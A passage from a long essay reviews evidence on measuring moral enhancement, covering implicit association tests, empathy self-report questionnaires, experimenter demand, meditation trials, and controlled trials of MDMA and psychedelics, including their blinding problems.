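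Correlations in this field vary widely around the average, and Kurdi and colleagues estimate that most lie between −0.14 and 0.32. They also criticise the underlying studies, half of which had 40 participants or fewer. They found no significant link between implicit tests and four kinds of behaviour, including helping others and dividing resources, which economic games try to measure. There were few studies of either, so this may be a lack of evidence. But a team using a dictator game to confirm an IAT result would have little reason to expect the two to agree.

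### When the score moves and behaviour does not

These correlations, like those for the games, compare different people. Unlike the games, implicit tests also have a large body of evidence on what happens when scores change. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, by Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues (2019), combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies tried to shift implicit scores by various methods, such as pairing a group with positive words or giving people a goal to be fair.

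Many procedures changed implicit scores, although the effects were often smaller than 0.3 SD, well below the 0.8 SD in the first propranolol trial. They changed explicit attitudes less, and their effects on behaviour were generally trivial. Forscher and colleagues also tested whether the procedures changed behaviour by changing implicit scores, and found no evidence that they did.

Implicit bias may still affect behaviour, since only a minority of the studies measured behaviour, most procedures took a single session, and noise in the IAT makes mediation harder to detect. But if lower scores reliably led to better behaviour, an analysis of this size should have found some sign of it.

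Lai and colleagues (2016) tested how long the changes last, in two studies with 6,321 participants. They compared eight procedures meant to reduce racial bias and one sham. All nine, including the sham, lowered IAT scores immediately. None still had an effect several hours to several days later, and none changed explicit preferences. The researchers used a shortened IAT, which is less reliable than the full version, but with so many participants this probably matters little.

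These studies did not test propranolol, and a drug might work differently from a short exercise. But both propranolol trials tested people within a few hours of a single dose, when even the sham procedure in Lai's studies might have looked successful. Terbeck and colleagues say further research should test whether the effect would persist with regular treatment and outside the laboratory.

### The defenders' replies

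Keith Payne and two colleagues argued in 2017 that the IAT is better at measuring situations than people. Individual scores fluctuate, but the averages of cities and countries are stable, perhaps because residents share the same surroundings and stereotypes. This may justify using the IAT to study regions, but it makes the results of a drug trial harder to interpret. A pill does not change a volunteer's neighbourhood, so if her score reflects her surroundings and falls after she takes one, the drug may only have changed how those surroundings affect her speed on the test.

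Greenwald and colleagues instead side with a later analysis, which found that the IAT measures stable features of individuals, but noisily. That would help a drug trial, which compares groups, but the trial would not show whether the drug had changed the stable feature or something else that affects response times.

Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek argued in 2015 that small effects add up. With a correlation of 0.10, someone with an above-average IAT score has about a 53% chance of being above average in discrimination, which hardly matters in one encounter but could matter over thousands of job interviews or police stops. By the same argument, a small improvement in behaviour from propranolol would be worth having because so many people take it, but a trial would still have to detect that improvement. If behaviour moved in line with the correlation, a drug that lowered IAT scores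 by 0.8 SD would reduce discrimination by 0.08 SD, and researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results of Forscher and colleagues suggest that the reduction would be even smaller.

The most useful reply for a drug trial is that many studies paired the IAT with the wrong behaviour. Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.37 between the IAT and behaviour in studies that were strong on five design features, such as setting out to test that link and comparing how people treated members of two groups instead of one. This estimate is probably too high, because it comes from a small subset of the data. But a propranolol trial could copy these features by asking volunteers to assess equally qualified black and white job applicants, and it could add the flower and insect test to check for arousal. If the 0.37 correlation held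 for changes caused by the drug, about 180 people in each group would be enough.

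## Questionnaires on empathy and kindness

Researchers often measure empathy and kindness by asking people about themselves, because most people will readily say that they are kind, though few will admit to prejudice. A questionnaire costs almost nothing, and the answers can draw on years of a person's life, whereas a dictator game records a single decision. The drawback is that volunteers are rating themselves.

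### What the questions ask

One of the most widely used empathy questionnaires is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis introduced in 1980. It has 28 statements, seven on each of four scales. The scales cover seeing things from other people's point of view, feeling concern for people in trouble, getting absorbed in fictional characters, and becoming distressed in emergencies.

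The respondent marks each statement from 0 (does not describe me well) to 4 (describes me very well). "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" counts towards empathic concern. Agreeing with some statements, such as one about not feeling very sorry for people who have problems, indicates less concern, so researchers reverse those scores, turning a 1 into a 3. Somebody whose seven answers are 3, 4, 2, 3, 3, 1 and 4 after reversal scores 20 out of 28. A total across all four scales would make little sense as a measure of goodness, since one scale gives points for panicking in an emergency.

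Other questionnaires ask about deeds. An altruism scale that Philippe Rushton and colleagues published in 1981 lists good turns and asks how often the respondent has done each, from never to very often. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that some items depend on circumstances. Only people in snowy places get the chance to push a stranger's car out of the snow, and whether someone gives strangers a lift may depend on how safe the neighbourhood is. The scale also suits short trials poorly, because it asks about past behaviour, which a drug cannot change. Answers to questions about tender feelings can change in an afternoon, which makes those questions more attractive to researchers but also makes it easier for scores to rise without any moral improvement.

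### Where an answer comes from

A woman who reads the statement about tender feelings has to search her memory for examples, and recent or flattering ones probably come to mind first. She also has to decide what "often" means, probably by comparing herself with people she knows. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which Mexicans rated themselves less sociable than Americans did, although recordings of their daily lives showed that the Mexicans were more sociable.

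Her answer also has to fit how she sees herself. In another study they cite, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on kindness, honesty and every other good quality the researchers asked about except obeying the law.

The prisoners may have believed what they wrote. Other people give answers they know to be too generous, especially when something depends on them. People who filled in a personality questionnaire for a job application scored 0.86 SD higher on fairness and 0.50 SD higher on sincerity than people who filled it in for research. Psychologists use the term social desirability for the tendency to give answers that look good. It doesn't always raise scores, because calling oneself extremely moral can seem immodest, and an applicant for a sales job might think it wise to claim to be only 70% honest. A promise of anonymity may make job applicants more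 candid, but it won't correct a prisoner's sincere opinion of himself.

### Self-ratings and performance

Psychologists can check one part of people's self-reported empathy, the ability to recognise other people's feelings, by testing it. In a typical test, people name the emotions shown in photographs of faces. In *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability* (2019), Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld pooled studies that had used both a questionnaire and a task of this kind. The self-ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in performance, a correlation of about 0.1. An earlier meta-analysis by Judith Hall and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.12.

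The questionnaires may still measure something, since they mostly ask what a person tends to do, whereas the tasks test what she can do when asked, and a perceptive person may seldom use her skill. Skill at reading faces is also not quite what enhancers want, since a con artist needs it too. Empathic concern is closer to the target, but there is no correct answer for how sorry somebody feels. Murphy (2019), in *The Varieties of Self-Reported Empathic Tendencies*, found that questionnaires on that side of empathy differ widely in content and that none separates more than one or two narrow aspects, so two trials that both report a rise in "empathy" may have found different changes.

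### What professors said and what they did

Researchers can sometimes compare answers about behaviour with records. In 2009 Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust sent a survey to 980 professors in five American states. Of the 573 who replied, 198 were ethicists, 208 were other philosophers and 167 were from other departments. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) reports that they asked the professors to rate the morality of various acts, then asked what they did themselves, and checked some of the answers.

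Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors what share of student emails they answered, and 84% claimed to answer at least 95%. The researchers had also sent them up to three emails that looked as though they came from students. Of the professors who claimed to answer every email, 122 were known to have received all three, and only 31% of these had replied to all of them. If they had answered 95% of their email, about 86% would have replied to all three. On average they answered about two thirds of the messages, hardly more than the other professors. Across all the professors, the correlation between claimed and observed replies was 0.14. The true correlation is probably higher, because three emails are a noisy measure and some professors later explained that they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they recognised. But noise does not explain why so many professors who claimed to answer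 every email did not.

Membership in the American Philosophical Association was easier to check. Among philosophers not on its membership list, 44% of ethicists and 39% of non-ethicists said they belonged to their discipline's main society.

The professors were much more accurate about voting. Nearly all of those who said they had voted in the 2008 presidential election, and whose records the researchers could find, had done so. They slightly underestimated how many elections they had voted in since 2000. A presidential vote is a single, memorable act, whereas a question like "what percentage of student emails do you answer?" leaves room for wishful thinking. The answers about meat fit this explanation. Of the people who reported eating meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal, though at most 14% should have if their reports were accurate. Researchers who must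 rely on self-reports would do better to ask about the last occasion than about general habits.

The study also bears on moral education, because ethicists have spent years thinking about right and wrong. Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy, yet 37% of ethicists had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of those professors. The ethicists did not behave significantly better on any issue. People weren't randomly assigned to become ethicists, so this doesn't prove that studying ethics has no effect, but it does show that a group can hold stricter views without behaving much differently. Views about honesty were also a poor guide to how honestly people answered, since philosophers who gave two or more suspicious answers rated dishonesty in surveys as worse than other philosophers did. Another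 team surveyed 417 German-speaking professors, according to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019), but it relied on self-reports, so it could not test whether they actually acted on their views.

### Expectancy and experimenter demand

Random assignment balances ordinary exaggeration across groups, but a treatment can also change how much people exaggerate, in two well-known ways. A volunteer who finishes an eight-week compassion course and believes that such courses work may notice her kind moments and overlook the unkind ones. This is expectancy, a change in answers or behaviour caused by believing that one has had an effective treatment. Or she may privately doubt that the course did anything but give the answers she thinks the researchers want, which is called experimenter demand.

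In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, the economists De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured how much people's behaviour changes when they are told what the researchers want. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks. Some participants read a weak prompt, saying that the researchers expected people with these instructions to do more (or less) than they normally would. Others read a strong prompt, saying that they would be doing the researchers a favour by doing more (or less). The table shows the gap, in standard deviations, between participants prompted to do more and those prompted to do less.

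| Task | Weak prompts | Strong prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Trust game, investor | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Trust game, trustee | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.13 | 0.60 |

De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest, because most experiments reveal less about their purpose than even the weak prompt did. That seems fair for an online task about saving or investing, but enhancement trials are more vulnerable. The prompts changed behaviour more in most of the games these trials use than in the average task, and a compassion course makes its purpose obvious for weeks.

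The dictator game shows how large the problem could be. Without a prompt, people gave away about 30% of the money. A weak prompt to give more raised giving by 0.26 SD, and a strong one by 0.57 SD. Even the weak prompt's effect is slightly larger than the smallest effect that the testosterone trial of 1,000 men could reliably detect. Paying people did not protect against this, since they responded to the prompts about equally whether the money was real or imaginary. In a version where the same people played with and without a prompt, the *Online Appendix* by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth classes 180 of 266 people as having complied with a request to give more, and only seven as having done the opposite.

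### Meditation and compassion

Meditation is a good place to look for these effects, because many people already believe that it makes them kinder, and participants know whether they are meditating. Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults and combined 16 of them in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between meditating and better scores on measures of social feeling or behaviour was 0.26, equivalent to roughly half a standard deviation.

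The gains were in compassion (0.37) and empathy (0.44). Connectedness, aggression and prejudice did not change significantly, and the effects on aggression and prejudice were only 0.11 each. Kreplin and colleagues report that compassion rose only when the control group was passive, meaning that its members waited for their turn, and only when the meditation teacher had co-written the study.

Their numbers support a weaker claim. The average effect on compassion was about the same in trials with a waiting list (0.36) and in trials with an active control, such as a time-management course or a nature video (0.37). The second effect was not significant, but only because its confidence interval was wide, from −0.04 to 0.78. The effect varied more with the teacher, from 0.42 when an author taught the course to 0.26 when somebody else or a recording did, but this difference was not significant.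 Kreplin and colleagues acknowledge that an author who teaches may bias the results, or may simply teach with more conviction.

The trials' measures give a better reason for doubt. Most of the compassion studies trained participants to focus on feelings of love and kindness towards themselves and others, then gave them a self-compassion scale, on which people rate how kindly they treat themselves. Participants were therefore reporting on feelings they had rehearsed for weeks. Even a real rise in self-compassion would not show that they treated anybody else better.

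Kreplin and colleagues also graded 61% of the studies as weak and none as strong, and only one controlled for expectations. Nearly half reported results that just missed statistical significance, often treating them as findings. One paper called a p-value of 0.069 marginally significant when the result favoured meditation, then on the next page called the same value not significant when that suited the hypothesis.

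*Spreading positive change*, a later and more favourable review, cites a study by Böckler and colleagues in which up to nine months of compassion training increased altruistically motivated behaviour. The review also describes gains after a few minutes of practice. Long training is a more plausible way to change character, but people who have spent months on compassion exercises know well what the researchers hope to see.

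### When the standard moves

Expectancy and demand usually make a treatment look better than it is. Self-ratings can also make a good treatment look bad, because of a response shift, in which the treatment changes the standard by which people rate themselves. For example, people may rate themselves as more sexist after a training course teaches them to notice their own sexism.

Suppose ten people around Anna could use her help in a typical week. At first she notices five of them and helps four. A questionnaire asks how often she helps when somebody needs it, on a scale from 0 to 100, and she truthfully answers 80. Then she takes a course that makes her more attentive and scrupulous. She now notices all ten and helps six.

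| | Notices | Helps | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| After the course | 10 | 6 | 60 |

Anna now helps 50% more people, but her score has fallen by 20 points because she judges herself by a higher standard. A control group would not reveal the mistake, because only people who took the course have changed their standard. If enough participants were like Anna, researchers would conclude that the course made people less helpful.

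The shift can go the other way. A treatment that made people more forgiving of their own faults would raise their ratings even if their behavior stayed the same. This is another reason to be careful with self-compassion training.

Some evaluators ask participants to rate their former selves again after a training course. Anna now realises that she used to help only four people out of ten, so she gives her old self 40, and the comparison with her current 60 correctly shows an improvement. But the method relies on her memory, and someone who merely believes in the course can produce the same apparent improvement by rating their past self too low.

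### Remedies

Researchers can ask people who know the participant to rate her. Friends and colleagues see some behaviour that she overlooks, and averaging several ratings reduces error. But they see only part of her life, and participants tend to nominate friends who like them. Sun and Schwitzgebel note that these ratings tend to be even more flattering than self-ratings. The ideal informant knows the participant well but does not particularly like her, and such people are hard to recruit. In a trial, informants should also not know which treatment she had. Their ratings would then be useful for judging an eight-week course, but not a pill that wears off by the evening.

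Hidden measures, like the fake student emails or the request for help outside the London laboratory, largely remove demand effects because people don't know they are being tested. But like the laboratory tasks, each covers only a narrow range of behavior and provides little information about motives. Hidden measures also involve deception or private records, so researchers need safeguards. Schwitzgebel and Rust replaced names with codes so they could study groups without identifying individuals.

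Active controls give both groups the same time and attention, but the groups may still expect different benefits. Kreplin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who meditated expected much more benefit than people who did analytical training, although nobody had told them they were meditating. The psychologist Jonathan Smith created one of the most convincing control conditions in this field. He wrote a 71-page manual for a meditation technique he had made up, and a research assistant who did not know it was fake lectured participants on its merits. Participants then sat in a dark room for 20 minutes twice a day and thought about whatever they liked.

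Researchers can also ask volunteers which treatment they think they had. If about half of each group guesses correctly, the blinding probably worked. If most guess correctly, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have noticed either a side effect or a real benefit. Asking early, before any benefit could appear, makes the answers clearer. But asking early doesn't fix the blinding in a trial where almost everyone guesses correctly, as often happens with psychedelics.

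De Quidt and colleagues suggest repeating a few questions at the end of the study with a prompt about what the researchers expect, which takes little extra effort. This would put a rough limit on the effect of demand, though it would not detect a response shift. Suppose a course raises self-rated kindness by 0.3 SD. If telling the control group that the researchers expect high ratings raises theirs by 0.1 SD, demand is unlikely to explain the whole gain. If it raises them by 0.4 SD, participants in the course may have rated themselves higher only because they guessed its purpose.

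## MDMA and psychedelics as moral enhancers

Unlike antidepressants and heart drugs, MDMA and psychedelics are known for making many users feel closer to others for a few hours, and some users come away convinced that they have become kinder. MDMA works mainly by making brain cells release serotonin. The classic psychedelics, which include LSD and psilocybin (the active ingredient of "magic" mushrooms), directly stimulate one type of serotonin receptor and alter perception and the sense of self much more strongly than MDMA does. Researchers have given MDMA, LSD and psilocybin to healthy volunteers and scored the volunteers on economic games, moral dilemmas and empathy tests.

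### The proposal

In *Psychedelic Moral Enhancement*, the philosopher Brian Earp (2018) thinks the debate about moral bioenhancement is stuck between radical proposals that are probably unworkable or unwise, and sensible ones that are hard to tell apart from ordinary moral education or from drugs that help people think more clearly. He suggests that some psychedelics, used with care, would avoid both problems.

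*Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) summarises Earp's three conditions for a moral bioenhancer. It must work at least partly through biology. It must not simply turn one emotion up or down, because a judge with more empathy might acquit a defendant who is plainly guilty. And it must improve people in a broad, lasting way that adapts to different situations, not only by making them cleverer. Earp thinks psychedelics might qualify because some societies have used them for millennia, typically alongside spiritual practices, to encourage qualities that most people would call moral improvements. He limits his proposal to adults who choose to take the drugs, ideally as part of a wider effort to become better people.

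In *Psychedelics and Environmental Virtues*, Kirkham and Letheby argue that a psychedelic can help somebody develop "living in place", a virtue Kirkham had described earlier. It combines humility about how far people can control nature with wonder at it and respect for it. Psychedelics can cause vivid feelings of unity with the world, and a single moderate or high dose can leave people feeling more connected to nature long afterwards. People who feel this way also tend to behave in more environmentally friendly ways.

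The weak point is the step from the feeling to the behaviour. Feeling related to nature may predict green behaviour partly because people who spend years walking or gardening come to feel it and learn what damages the places they love. A drug could produce the feeling without that experience, and the person might still fly abroad every month. This would be a case of causal Goodhart. Living in place also requires sound judgement about technology, and a feeling of unity is not evidence of that judgement.

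Most placebo-controlled trials do not test either proposal. They give people a drug in a laboratory and score them within hours, whereas Earp imagines a drug that helps people who are already working on their character. A null result in such a trial is evidence against the claim that the drug makes people more moral by itself, but only weak evidence against Earp's proposal, and a positive result does little to support his proposal.

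### MDMA in games and dilemmas

*Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”* (Preller and Vollenweider, 2019) reviews the controlled experiments. The table shows their results for MDMA in moral dilemmas and games, together with those of Borissova and colleagues. A dose of 1 mg/kg is 70 mg for a 70 kg person.

| Dose | Task | Result compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 75 mg | Moral dilemmas | No change |
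| 75 mg | Social Value Orientation | No change |
| 75 mg | Trust game with strangers | No change |
| 1 mg/kg | Sharing with a friend or a stranger | More generous, but only to the friend |
| 100 mg | Dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, trust investments | No significant change |
| 100 mg | Ultimatum game (men only) | Fewer rejections of unfair offers |
| 100 mg | Repeated prisoner's dilemma (men only) | More cooperation with trustworthy partners |
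| 125 mg | Social Value Orientation | More generous choices by men, no change in women |

*No Evidence that MDMA-Induced Enhancement of Emotional Empathy Is Related to Peripheral Oxytocin Levels* (Kuypers, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) reports the trust result at 75 mg. In each session, 20 volunteers played 90 rounds against the recorded choices of earlier players, who would receive money according to the outcome. The volunteers trusted the other player in 56% of rounds after MDMA and 52% after the placebo, and repaid trust in 41% and 35%. Neither difference was significant, but a trial this small would probably detect only a large effect.

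At 125 mg of MDMA, men chose more generous divisions on the Social Value Orientation measure, but women did not. Preller and Vollenweider suggest that the women were already so generous on placebo that they had little room to change. That may be right, but a significant result in men and a nonsignificant one in women is not by itself evidence that the drug affects the sexes differently. The pooled increase that Vizeli and Liechti found on this measure was also not statistically significant.

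Borissova and colleagues provide the clearest null result. Their volunteers gave away only 5p more in the dictator game after MDMA than after the placebo. The confidence interval ran from 34p less to 50p more, so a large increase in generosity is unlikely at this dose. By the researchers' Bayes factor, the data on giving were about six times as likely if MDMA had no effect as they were under the alternative tested. The Bayes factor for trust investments was inconclusive.

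Other researchers have found changes at the same dose. In the ultimatum game, men on MDMA rejected fewer unfair offers. This may show forbearance or a weaker sense of justice, as it may after citalopram. The prisoner's dilemma result is easier to count as an improvement. Men on MDMA cooperated more with partners who had proved trustworthy, and they recovered more readily after a partner broke their trust. If the drug had just made them careless with money, they would presumably have cooperated more with everybody. Borissova and colleagues point out that repeated games give players feedback about each other, as real relationships do, and that the one-off games in their own trial may have missed effects that depend on that feedback.

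### Generosity towards friends

Whether volunteers were dealing with friends or strangers may explain more of the differences in the table than dose does. Kuypers's volunteers weighed 70 kg on average, so their 75 mg dose was almost the same as the 1 mg/kg that made people more generous to a friend in the other trial. The two results do not conflict, because Kuypers's trial involved only strangers and the other trial found no change towards strangers either. Most of the games in enhancement trials pair volunteers with strangers, so they could miss an increase in generosity towards friends.

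The political scientist Ahlskog (2017) separates three motives in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*: concern for oneself, for family and friends, and for everybody else. A person has limited money, time and effort to divide among them, so a drug that strengthens one motive can leave less for the others and may not be a moral improvement.

Suppose somebody divides £100 in proportion to the strength of each motive. This is a simple version of Ahlskog's model with made-up numbers.

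| | Herself | Friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (strengths 6, 3 and 1) | £60 | £30 | £10 |
| Concern for friends rises to 5 | £50 | £42 | £8 |
| Concern for herself falls to 4 | £50 | £38 | £13 |

In the second row, strangers lose £2 although she cares about them as much as before. In the third row, both groups gain. Ahlskog therefore recommends weakening self-interest instead of strengthening empathy. He thinks psychedelics might weaken self-interest because high doses weaken the sense of being separate from the rest of the world.

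The MDMA experiment cannot show whether strangers lose out when friends gain. Volunteers divided resources between themselves and one other person, as in the Social Value Orientation measure, so a friend's gain came out of the volunteer's own share. Ahlskog counts a change as an enhancement if it increases concern for someone without reducing it for anyone else, and MDMA would meet this standard on the evidence of this task alone. A better test would ask each volunteer to divide one sum between themselves, a friend and a charity. If the friend's extra money came out of the charity's share, that would suggest that warmer feelings towards friends could also lead an employer to give them jobs that other applicants deserved.

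Ahlskog's preferred route, reducing self-interest, helps others only if the remaining motives are good. Someone who stops caring about herself may put her effort into a cause that harms people. He excludes psychopaths from his model for a related reason, since they have little concern for others that reducing self-interest could bring out.

### Psilocybin and LSD

Fewer trials have tested psychedelics, with similar results. In one experiment, 24 volunteers judged moral dilemmas after 0.215 mg/kg of psilocybin, about 15 mg for a 70 kg person, and their judgements did not change. With 24 people, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Preller and Vollenweider add that psilocybin weakens the response to unpleasant things, so volunteers may have found the deaths in the stories less vivid. They also suggest that changes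 in moral judgement might need a higher dose, or appear only after the drug has worn off.

LSD made volunteers choose more generous divisions on the Social Value Orientation measure in an analysis that combined the 100 and 200 microgram groups. Psilocybin, like MDMA, made men reject fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Preller and Vollenweider warn that a drug that changes consciousness may also change how much people care about money. The MDMA ultimatum game experiment checked for this, but the psilocybin one did not. A volunteer who thinks five pounds is unimportant will give more of it away and turn down less of it, so neither choice is strong evidence of her concern for other people.

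### Feeling more and recognising less

The most consistent results come from the Multifaceted Empathy Test. Kuypers and colleagues showed volunteers 40 photographs of people in emotional situations. To measure cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise a feeling, they asked volunteers to choose which of four words described the person's emotion. To measure emotional empathy, they asked volunteers to rate from 1 to 9 how aroused the picture made them feel and how concerned they were for the person in it.

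MDMA, psilocybin and LSD have all raised emotional ratings, although one trial of 100 mg of MDMA in men found no change. In the trial by Kuypers and colleagues, the arousal rating rose from 4.02 after the placebo to 4.39 after MDMA, an increase of about 0.3 SD. Participants chose an average of 23.9 correct words after both. Psilocybin did not improve word choice either, and LSD made it worse.

The words in one half of the test have right answers, so wanting to look empathic does not help. The other half uses ratings, which have no right answers, so a volunteer who feels emotional, or believes that MDMA makes people caring, can easily circle a higher number. The rating for concern is in effect a short questionnaire. Borissova and colleagues asked people how six stories made them feel and found no effect of the drug.

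These drugs can also make people worse at recognising distress. At higher doses, MDMA reduced the ability to identify fear and anger in faces, and LSD reduced recognition of fear and sadness. Preller and Vollenweider think that this may make people more willing to approach others, which could help in psychotherapy. It is less obviously useful in a friend. Someone's emotional empathy score can rise because she shares other people's happiness more intensely, even though she has become less likely to notice when one of them is frightened.

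MDMA can also make rejection less upsetting. In Cyberball, a computerised ball game in which the other players stop throwing to the volunteer, people on 1.5 mg/kg of MDMA reported less damage to their mood and self-esteem, but they thought they had received more throws. After psilocybin, people counted the throws correctly and still felt less excluded. Either effect might make people less resentful, but neither shows that they would notice when their own group excluded somebody else.

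### When volunteers know what they took

Functional unblinding happens when a drug's effects reveal who has taken it in a trial meant to keep this secret. It is hard to avoid with MDMA and psychedelics, because a placebo does not cause euphoria or hallucinations.

Many volunteers also know how MDMA feels. Borissova and colleagues' volunteers had taken it a median of ten times before, and they reported a strong drug effect two hours after MDMA and hardly any after the vitamin C placebo. Kuypers and colleagues tried to disguise the treatment by giving everybody two capsules and a nasal spray on each test day, some of them dummies. But all their volunteers had used ecstasy before, and they felt more anxious, energetic, confused and elated after MDMA.

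Unblinding turns ordinary expectancy into a difference between treatments. If believing that one has taken the drug has the same effect in everybody,

observed difference = drug effect + (b₁ − b₀) × belief effect

where b₁ is the share of people on the drug who believe they took it, and b₀ is the share of people on the placebo who believe the same. Suppose that the belief raises ratings by 0.4 SD, that 95% of the drug group hold it, and that 15% of the placebo group do. Belief alone then produces a difference of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 SD, about as much as the rise in arousal ratings after MDMA. With perfect blinding the two shares would be equal and the second term would be zero. If everybody guesses correctly, no statistical adjustment can separate the two effects, because nobody took the drug without believing it and nobody believed it without taking the drug.

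The figure of 0.4 SD is an assumption, but it lies between the effects that weak and strong prompts had on dictator game gifts in experiments by de Quidt and colleagues. Disappointment can also widen the gap, since a volunteer who hoped for MDMA and feels nothing after an hour may rate her whole day lower.

Borissova's trial shows another way self-ratings can mislead. Volunteers felt closer to others two hours after MDMA than after the placebo, but their ratings were already higher on the MDMA day before they took the drug. The gap grew afterward, so MDMA probably had some effect, but measuring closeness only at two hours would have exaggerated it.

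Unblinding makes null results more convincing. Most of Borissova's volunteers probably knew when they had taken MDMA, and anyone who expected it to make them generous could have acted accordingly, yet the amounts they gave hardly changed. Members of the same team had earlier studied people who took their own ecstasy at home. Those users played more generously in the dictator and ultimatum games and rated faces as more trustworthy, but they knew what they had taken, and the study compared them with other people instead of testing the same people twice. Homes are also friendlier than laboratories, so blinding may not be the only reason for the different results.

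One remedy is a comparison drug that people can also feel. In a trial with 30 volunteers, 75 mg of MDMA raised emotional empathy and 40 mg of the stimulant methylphenidate did not, so the rise was not just a response to feeling drugged. The control is imperfect because experienced users may be able to tell the two drugs apart, and people expect empathy from MDMA and concentration from methylphenidate. If researchers also ask volunteers to guess their treatment, anyone on methylphenidate who is sure they took MDMA will be particularly informative.

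### What lasts

An acute experiment can show that a drug changes a score while it is active, but moral enhancement, at least as Earp defines it, has to last longer. Preller and Vollenweider cite studies in which people reported positive social changes (including more altruism) 1, 2, 6 and 14 months after one or two doses of psilocybin. People in another study reported similar changes a year after taking LSD.

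It is hard to say what produced these reports. When a trial gives everyone both the drug and the placebo, it has no untreated group at the 14-month follow-up, so researchers cannot tell what would have happened anyway. Volunteers also know by then that they have had the drug, so expectancy can raise their self-ratings, and a response shift can lower them.

Ratings by friends and colleagues are hard to keep blind in trials of MDMA and psychedelics. Few people will keep quiet for a year about an experience that mattered to them, and a friend who has heard the story may look for changes. It would be safer to ask the friend about specific actions, such as whether the volunteer visited a sick relative in the past month, than to ask whether she has become more caring.

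One study used an empathy test instead of a general self-rating. Participants' emotional empathy scores were higher the morning after a psilocybin retreat, but a week later the rise remained only for pictures of negative emotions. Participants chose the drug, the company and the setting together, so the study cannot separate the effect of psilocybin from that of a few days away among friendly people. The test scores were also still self-ratings, which expectations can change.

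In small clinical studies, some patients who took psilocybin to stop smoking said they did more for others afterwards, and 12 of 19 people interviewed a year after MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress reported better relationships. Recovery may explain much of this. Someone who is no longer afraid to leave the house can help her neighbours more often without having become a better person than she was before the trauma.

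### Users and non-users

Surveys can cover far more people than experiments, but people choose whether to take drugs, and users differ from non-users. In *Examining associations between MDMA/ecstasy and classic psychedelic use and impairments in social functioning*, Jones, Lipson and Wang (2023) analysed a national survey of 214,505 adults, 21,195 of whom had used MDMA at least once. Respondents reported how much difficulty they had dealing with strangers and taking part in social activities during their worst month of the past year.

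After the researchers adjusted for age, income, other drug use and similar factors, MDMA users had 8% lower odds than non-users of reporting more difficulty with strangers. If 20% of non-users had such difficulty, about 19% of comparable MDMA users would. LSD users had 13% higher odds, so the figure for them would be about 22%. Psilocybin users did not differ significantly from non-users on any of the four outcomes.

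The opposite results for MDMA and LSD are a reason for caution. If both were causal, one drug would make people slightly better with strangers and the other slightly worse. The results could also arise because sociable people go to parties where others take MDMA. Jones and colleagues cite evidence that MDMA users are more extraverted, but the survey did not measure extraversion. They also excluded anyone who had avoided strangers or social activities entirely from the difficulty scores, which could leave out some of the people with the most severe problems. People can also be at ease in company and still treat others badly.

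Preller and Vollenweider describe studies in which recreational MDMA users were better than non-users at recognising feelings and less selfish when dividing money with a stranger, but did not have higher emotional empathy. Controlled experiments with single doses mostly find the reverse, with MDMA increasing emotional empathy but not improving recognition of feelings or making people much more generous towards strangers. Long-term use might have effects that single doses do not, but it seems at least as likely that the users were already different before they took the drug.

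Ahlskog cites a study in which convicted offenders who had used psychedelics were less likely to reoffend, while users of other drugs were more likely to. Reoffending is a much more important outcome than a game score, because less crime means fewer victims. But offenders who choose LSD may be less violent, or have cheaper habits, than those who choose heroin or cocaine. Only an experiment could separate the drugs' effects from these differences between users, and prisoners are poorly placed to refuse to take part in one.

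### The sceptics

In *Psychedelics for Moral Bioenhancement in Healthy Individuals*, the biochemist Tang (2025) argues that giving psilocybin to healthy people to improve them morally would violate doctors' duty to do no harm. The drug can cause fear, confusion and, rarely, psychosis, and some users have persistent visual disturbances. Tang accepts these risks for patients with severe depression but not for healthy people, because nobody has shown that psilocybin improves their morality. He cites the null results from moral dilemmas.

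The dilemma results are weaker evidence than Tang suggests, since a change in either direction would not have shown whether people had become better. Tang anticipates this objection and replies that if dilemmas cannot show moral improvement, neither can measures of empathy or happiness. He wants an agreed measure before anyone claims success. His reply is a fair one to enthusiasts who cite empathy scores, but no existing treatment, including moral education, could meet his demand. His argument about harm is strongest against compulsory use, which Earp does not defend. Adults accept risks for goals such as climbing mountains, and moral improvement seems at least as worthy a goal if they understand how uncertain the benefit is.

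The two sides disagree more deeply about the hallucinations. Tang hopes chemists will find a version of psilocybin that relieves depression without causing them, and suggests this version might be acceptable as a way to increase empathy and happiness. Kirkham and Letheby think people change because of the experience of unity. If they are right, a drug without the experience would be safer but would not produce the change they want. A trial could compare the two versions, and it would be easier to blind than most trials.

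Nicolas Langlitz and colleagues argued in 2021 that the effects of psychedelics depend heavily on culture and surroundings. Schleim (2022), in *Grounded in Biology*, replies that this difficulty applies to drugs in general and that pharmacologists can study it. He cites a classic experiment in which people who received adrenaline without knowing what to expect became more euphoric in amusing company and angrier in company meant to provoke them. He also argues that people should decide for themselves which moral changes count as improvements.

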